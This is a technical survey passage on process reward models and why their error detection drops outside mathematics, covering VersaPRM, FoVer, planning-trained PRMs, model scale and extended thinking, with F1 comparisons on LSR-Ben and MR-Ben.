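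Evidence for the weakness itself now also comes from a benchmark other than LSR-Ben. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) tested mathematics PRMs on MR-Ben, where the same three models wrote the solutions in every subject. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 of 55.5 in mathematics, 39.5 in chemistry, 36.4 in physics, 23.5 in medicine, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. Solution length can't explain these gaps, and ordinary prompted critics did about as well in biology as in mathematics. The mathematics errors may have been unusually easy for a specialist to find, but this is the best evidence so far that a mathematics PRM loses much of its ability when the subject changes.

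### Three PRMs with broader training

LSR-Ben includes three PRMs trained on more than ordinary mathematics solutions. VersaPRM was trained on solutions in 14 subject categories. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer-Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on formal logic and formal proofs. Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL was trained on planning puzzles. It appears to be a version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B that Pisano and Navigli trained further, since both papers report a ProcessBench score of 73.6 for it.

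According to their developers, VersaPRM and the planning PRM both started as mathematics PRMs, and half of FoVer's training steps come from formal logic. Sun and colleagues instead describe the first two as trained exclusively outside mathematics and FoVer as trained only on mathematics.

The table compares their F1 scores with those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | VersaPRM | FoVer-Qwen2.5-7B | Planning PRM |
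|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 22.9 | 44.3 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| Physics | 34.6 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 37.4 |
| Chemistry | 32.5 | 22.4 | 27.1 | 34.6 |
| Computer science | 20.1 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 27.6 |
| Abduction | 3.9 | 40.0 | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Analogy | 40.7 | 54.2 | 26.6 | 44.4 |
| Mixed logic | 27.7 | 41.0 | 24.2 | 34.2 |
| Deduction | 22.2 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| Induction | 33.9 | 39.3 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
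| *LSR-Ben average* | 26.5 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 28.8 |
| *ProcessBench* | 73.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 73.6 |

### VersaPRM: solutions from many subjects

To build VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K, then trained the resulting PRM on 84,098 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given each solution with the correct answer and marked the first bad step, if there was one.

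The researchers estimate that about a quarter of these solutions have wrong labels, based on a small check in which they agreed with the labeller on 83% of 30 solutions that it had passed and 70% of 60 that it had faulted. The sample of 30 questions contains only about two per category, too few to tell whether the labels are worse in some subjects than in others.

The labelling instructions also define a bad step more broadly than LSR-Ben does. A step counts as bad if it is wrong, hard to verify or off-topic, or if it leads to a dead end. A PRM that learned this definition would sometimes flag true statements, and those flags count as false alarms on LSR-Ben.

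VersaPRM's results are very uneven. Compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it scored 21 points higher in biology and 36 points higher in abduction, but 10 points lower in chemistry and 11 points lower in deduction. In chemistry it located fewer errors (15.7% against 20.5%) and also accepted far fewer correct solutions (39.3% against 77.7%), so strictness alone is unlikely to explain the low score. VersaPRM's unstable thresholds may partly explain its score in deduction. Threshold tuning may also have helped it in abduction, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had none.

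Solution length does not seem to explain VersaPRM's result in deduction. The deduction solutions average 21 steps, compared with about 6 labelled steps per solution in VersaPRM's training data. But the analogy solutions average almost 17 steps, and VersaPRM got its highest score on those.

#### Possible overlap with the test

VersaPRM's training questions and LSR-Ben's science questions both come from MMLU-Pro. Zeng and colleagues kept their training questions separate from their own test questions, but other researchers built LSR-Ben later, and Sun and colleagues do not report removing VersaPRM's training questions from it. Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 questions per category, and LSR-Ben has about 400 solutions in each science subject, nearly all to different questions. With samples this large, some questions are probably in both sets.

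Questions shared with VersaPRM's training data could explain part of its lead in biology. They can't explain its scores in logic, where LSR-Ben uses other datasets, and they evidently gave it little advantage in chemistry. Both datasets are public, so anyone could settle the matter by rerunning the science test without the shared questions.

#### New data or a different underlying model?

Sun and colleagues did not test the mathematics PRM that was further trained to make VersaPRM, so there is no LSR-Ben score from before the broader training. VersaPRM's lead over the Qwen PRM in biology could therefore come from its underlying model rather than from the broader training, since VersaPRM builds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B builds on a model specialised in mathematics.

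Results from Pisano and Navigli suggest that the underlying model explains little of VersaPRM's 21-point lead. They trained Llama and Qwen PRMs on PRM800K with the same method and tested them on MR-Ben. In biology, the Llama PRM scored 25.0 and the Qwen PRM 21.9. If the difference is similar on LSR-Ben, most of the lead must come from something else, such as VersaPRM's broader training or the overlap.

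The underlying model still seems to affect how much a PRM gains from new data. When Zeng and colleagues used the MMLU-Pro solutions to train a PRM built on Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, it was worse than VersaPRM at choosing answers. They attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. If they are right, labelled steps mainly teach a PRM to use knowledge it already has.

They also compared two training sets of equal size, one containing only the mathematics questions and the other a random mix of subjects. Training on the mix led to better answer selection, even in mathematics. This suggests that the variety of subjects helped VersaPRM, beyond any benefit from familiarity with the MMLU-Pro format. But these comparisons measured answer selection, not error detection.

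In another experiment, the team had a language model insert 73,829 faulty steps, including false facts and contradictions, into correct solutions. Adding them to the training data made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped slightly in subjects far from mathematics. Inserted errors may be less useful than natural ones for training as well as for testing.

### FoVer: labels from formal checks

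Noisy labels are one possible reason for VersaPRM's uneven results. FoVer avoids most of this noise because a program checks each training step.

For logic, the program is Z3. Suppose the premises are "if a pipe bursts, the cellar floods" and "a pipe has burst", and the next step concludes that the cellar floods. Z3 combines the premises with the opposite conclusion, that the cellar does not flood, and looks for a case in which all three statements are true. No such case exists, so the step is valid. If the second premise had instead been that the cellar flooded, and the step had concluded that a pipe had burst, Z3 would have found a case in which the water came from somewhere else and labelled the step wrong. The actual training problems use letters instead of pipes and cellars.

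The other half of the data comes from grade-school mathematics. Qwen 2.5 7B translated word problems into formal statements and wrote proofs of them. Isabelle then checked each step of a proof, assuming the other steps were correct. In total, Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

These labels train a PRM on logic and calculation but on almost no facts about the world. Statements made of letters can't contain factual errors such as a wrong molar mass, and the proofs take their numbers from the problem.

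Training on formal steps helped with mathematics written in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the chance that a random wrong step scored lower than a random correct one rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Outside mathematics, Kamoi and colleagues tested how well verifiers select an answer from seven solutions. With the Llama version, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.2% on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 90.0% to 96.0% on tracking shuffled objects. On MMLU-Pro questions that need no mathematics, it fell from 56.8% to 54.8%, a difference of about five questions. These results are consistent with formal labels improving the checking of inferences without adding knowledge. But the Qwen version, the one tested on LSR-Ben, showed no statistically significant gain on any of the six tests furthest from its training.

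The Llama version's gains may come more from learning to judge steps than from learning logic. Kamoi and colleagues also trained one PRM on the logic half of the data and another on the proofs. Over five tests, the untrained model averaged 75.3%, the logic PRM 79.4% and the proof PRM 80.4%. Proofs about word problems helped about as much as logic puzzles did, even on tests with no mathematics. A Llama PRM trained on mathematics labels from repeated completion also improved on some of the same tests, though by less.

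LSR-Ben provides little evidence that formal logic training helps a model find errors in ordinary arguments. Its deduction set comes from FOLIO, whose problems need only the kind of logic FoVer was trained on. Yet FoVer scored 22.7 on that set, only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained on mathematics, which scored 22.2. The formal training could still have helped, because FoVer's underlying model is weaker in mathematics and Sun and colleagues did not test that model without the training.

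Formal training may also have made FoVer too strict. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a solution rounds 5.444… to 5.44 partway through. The Llama model without FoVer training scored the step 1.00 and the FoVer version scored it 0.68, although the rounding did no harm. On LSR-Ben, FoVer accepted 69.2% of correct solutions in biology but only 40.8% in physics and 36.4% in chemistry. If its false alarms were independent across steps, it would be wrongly flagging about 3% of correct steps in biology and 8% in physics and chemistry. Harmless rounding is common in physics and chemistry, so such strictness could explain the lower acceptance rates there, but someone would have to read the flagged steps to confirm it.

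There is also no settled theory of why formal labels should help with informal reasoning. *VeriBound* (2026) makes this point about earlier work and offers mathematical bounds of its own. One of them limits the error of Best-of-K selection to

K · ε · (1 − p)^(K−1),

where K is the number of solutions, ε the step-level error and p the share of solutions that are correct. For any fixed ε, this shrinks towards zero as K grows. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, found a ceiling on accuracy for any verifier that keeps accepting some share of wrong solutions. The bound presumably depends on assumptions that exclude such a verifier. It also concerns choosing answers, so it can't explain why a PRM locates or misses an error.

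### Planning puzzles

Pisano and Navigli also use a program to label steps, but their labels measure something different. They describe puzzles in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and treat each action in a plan as a step of reasoning. A planning program that always finds a shortest solution then helps to grade each action:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
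| Forces the plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Is allowed but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Is part of a shortest plan | 1 |

In Sokoban, for example, a robot pushes boxes onto target squares. Pushing a box into a corner away from its target is allowed, but the box can never come out, so the action scores 0.25. These scores combine correctness with progress, whereas in a written solution every statement in a detour can be true.

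The full dataset has nearly a million steps from 11 kinds of puzzle, put into English with fixed templates. Pisano and Navigli mostly combined a sample of it with an equally large set of mathematics solutions, because the templates lack the variety of normal reasoning. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the puzzles. The table shows F1 on MR-Ben without and with the planning data.

| PRM | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Logic |
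|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.5 → 56.1 | 36.4 → 36.2 | 39.5 → 42.7 | 22.8 → 29.6 | 23.5 → 26.7 | 19.0 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 47.5 → 53.6 | 40.0 → 45.0 | 29.7 → 37.6 | 21.9 → 27.1 | 23.9 → 30.0 | 22.4 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on PRM800K | 39.3 → 44.4 | 30.7 → 42.1 | 27.3 → 36.4 | 25.0 → 36.6 | 24.0 → 35.5 | 22.4 → 28.1 |

The Llama PRM gained more than 11 points in both biology and medicine after training on added puzzles about boxes, which contain no biology or medicine. Missing facts therefore can't fully explain its earlier low scores. Pisano and Navigli suggest that planning teaches a PRM to check whether the conditions for a step hold. In a sample of 100 cases, they found that PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching unjustified assumptions. The larger training set could also explain the last two rows, since adding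 the puzzles doubled the amount of data.

Results on LSR-Ben suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the first row. After the planning training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located more errors and accepted fewer correct solutions in all nine subdomains. On average, the share of errors it located rose from 18.2% to 21.2%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 78.0% to 67.1%. A stricter threshold could have had much the same effect without any improvement in the PRM's judgment. In biology, its F1 rose by 7 points on MR-Ben but by less than 1 on LSR-Ben, possibly because strictness lowers F1 more on LSR-Ben's longer solutions.

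Training on planning puzzles improved the PRM's error detection even on Rooms, a kind of puzzle that Pisano and Navigli left out of the training data. The share of errors it located in Rooms rose from 9.5% to 83.1%, while it still accepted 98.9% of correct solutions. But the share of errors it located in LSR-Ben's abduction set rose only from 2.0% to 4.0%. The abduction problems are also synthetic puzzles with stated rules, so training a PRM to check whether actions obey rules evidently doesn't teach it to detect when a solution stops short of the deepest cause.

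### Finer labels and error types

A PRM can also be trained on more detailed labels for the same solutions. Developers often merge PRM800K's neutral steps with the positive ones, but Pisano and Navigli kept all three labels and trained their PRM to predict a graded score. Its average F1 on MR-Ben outside mathematics was 27.6, compared with 21.4 for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on two labels. Adding planning data then raised it to 33.5, about the same gain as from the change in labels.

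Here, too, the PRM became stricter. With graded scores, it located 48.4% of errors on OlympiadBench, up from 35.7%, but accepted only 56.0% of correct solutions, down from 87.3%. A PRM trained to give neutral steps a middling score will tend to flag more of them.

PathFinder-PRM takes this idea further by classifying the error before it scores the step. This could help if a single score mixes checks that require different skills, such as redoing a multiplication and comparing a step with an earlier one. It would help less with a false molar mass, because a PRM that doesn't detect that the figure is false can't classify the error. Sun and colleagues did not include PathFinder-PRM among the 13 PRMs they tested. A fair test would compare it with a single-score PRM trained on the same solutions, and check whether it locates more errors without raising more false alarms.

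### A larger model

On LSR-Ben, the mathematics PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored about 11 points higher on average than its 7B version, compared with about 5 points higher on ProcessBench. The larger PRM located more errors on LSR-Ben (26.7% against 18.2%) and also accepted more correct solutions (82.2% against 78.0%), whereas in the planning data these two kinds of accuracy did not improve together.

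This result fits the idea that PRMs need knowledge from their underlying model, because larger language models usually know more. But larger models are usually also better at following an argument, which could explain the result too. The biggest gain was in computer science, where F1 rose from 20.1 to 46.2 and logical errors are more common than knowledge-based ones. In biology, where knowledge-based errors are the most common type, F1 rose by 11 points, about the average gain.

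### Longer thinking

Extended thinking doesn't change what a model has learned, so it comes closer to isolating how well a verifier uses its knowledge and skills. Sun and colleagues ran seven prompted critics with it switched off and on. These are the F1 scores from the later version of LSR-Ben:

| Critic | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Biology | Chemistry | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
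| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 58.9 | 47.3 → 58.1 | 43.7 → 52.1 | 54.4 → 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 55.3 → 56.5 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 → 81.0 | 55.4 → 56.7 | 49.9 → 51.0 | 50.3 → 53.6 | 71.4 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 76.5 | 36.7 → 45.4 | 41.7 → 44.0 | 26.3 → 44.0 | 22.0 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 → 76.0 | 34.4 → 42.3 | 38.1 → 45.1 | 29.0 → 37.5 | 24.7 → 16.4 |
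| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 75.7 | 34.5 → 39.8 | 37.5 → 39.0 | 25.6 → 36.0 | 19.9 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 → 73.6 | 29.3 → 32.5 | 35.1 → 35.9 | 22.0 → 35.8 | 19.0 → 5.8 |

Thinking improved all seven critics on average, so some of their earlier mistakes came from not using abilities they already had. But the average gain was about 10 points on ProcessBench and only 5 on LSR-Ben. For most critics, thinking widened the gap between mathematics and other subjects.

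With thinking on, Qwen3-4B, the smallest critic, scored 73.6 on ProcessBench and 5.8 in abduction, almost the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 73.5 and 3.9. PRMs are therefore not the only models that are strong in mathematics but fail almost completely in abduction. The cause could be training that concentrates on mathematics, whether the model learns to score steps or to think at length. However, Qwen3-32B improved in abduction by 11 points, so size also matters. Sun and colleagues report only F1 for the runs with thinking, so it is unclear whether the smaller models missed more errors or rejected more correct solutions.

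Unlike the critics in the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 gained more from thinking in biology (10.8 points) than in chemistry (8.4). This casts some doubt on the idea that thinking mainly helps with calculation. It may also help a model recall facts, although GPT-5.5 could have gained by raising fewer false alarms.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely improved. If their visible answers already contain enough reasoning, their remaining mistakes may involve missing factual knowledge or solutions with doubtful labels. Sun and colleagues also used different thinking levels, "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Gemini. They ran each of these two models only once, so Gemini's 0.6-point gain could easily be chance.

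With thinking on, three of the seven critics did worse on analogies and the other four did slightly better. This is only weak support for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that thinking works poorly for analogies because it leads models to overthink a simple comparison.

### Outside help

A verifier that lacks a fact could look it up, and one that calculates badly could run a program. Med-PRM, a PRM for medicine, consults documents when it judges a step. Sun and colleagues did not test it or any other PRM with outside help on LSR-Ben.

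Giving a PRM documents or a calculator would be a good test of why it fails if the errors were sorted by type. If missing facts are the problem, documents should help it locate more knowledge-based errors but make little difference to computational ones. A calculator should help mainly with computational errors. The test would also need a run with irrelevant documents, because any extra text might change how strict the PRM is.

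The labelling experiment for VersaPRM shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the information in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues removed the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labeller's prompt, then checked the same kinds of solutions again. Agreement with the researchers fell from 70% to 62% on solutions that the labeller had originally faulted, and from 83% to 7% on those it had passed. Without the answer and definitions, the labeller must have rejected nearly all the solutions that the researchers considered correct.

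The reference answer may have mattered less than this drop suggests, because Zeng and colleagues removed the definitions at the same time. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a close relative of the labeller, accepted 89% of the correct solutions on LSR-Ben without a reference answer, so the labeller might also have accepted most of them with a different prompt. A PRM doesn't normally have a reference answer, since there is no need to use one to choose an answer that is already known.
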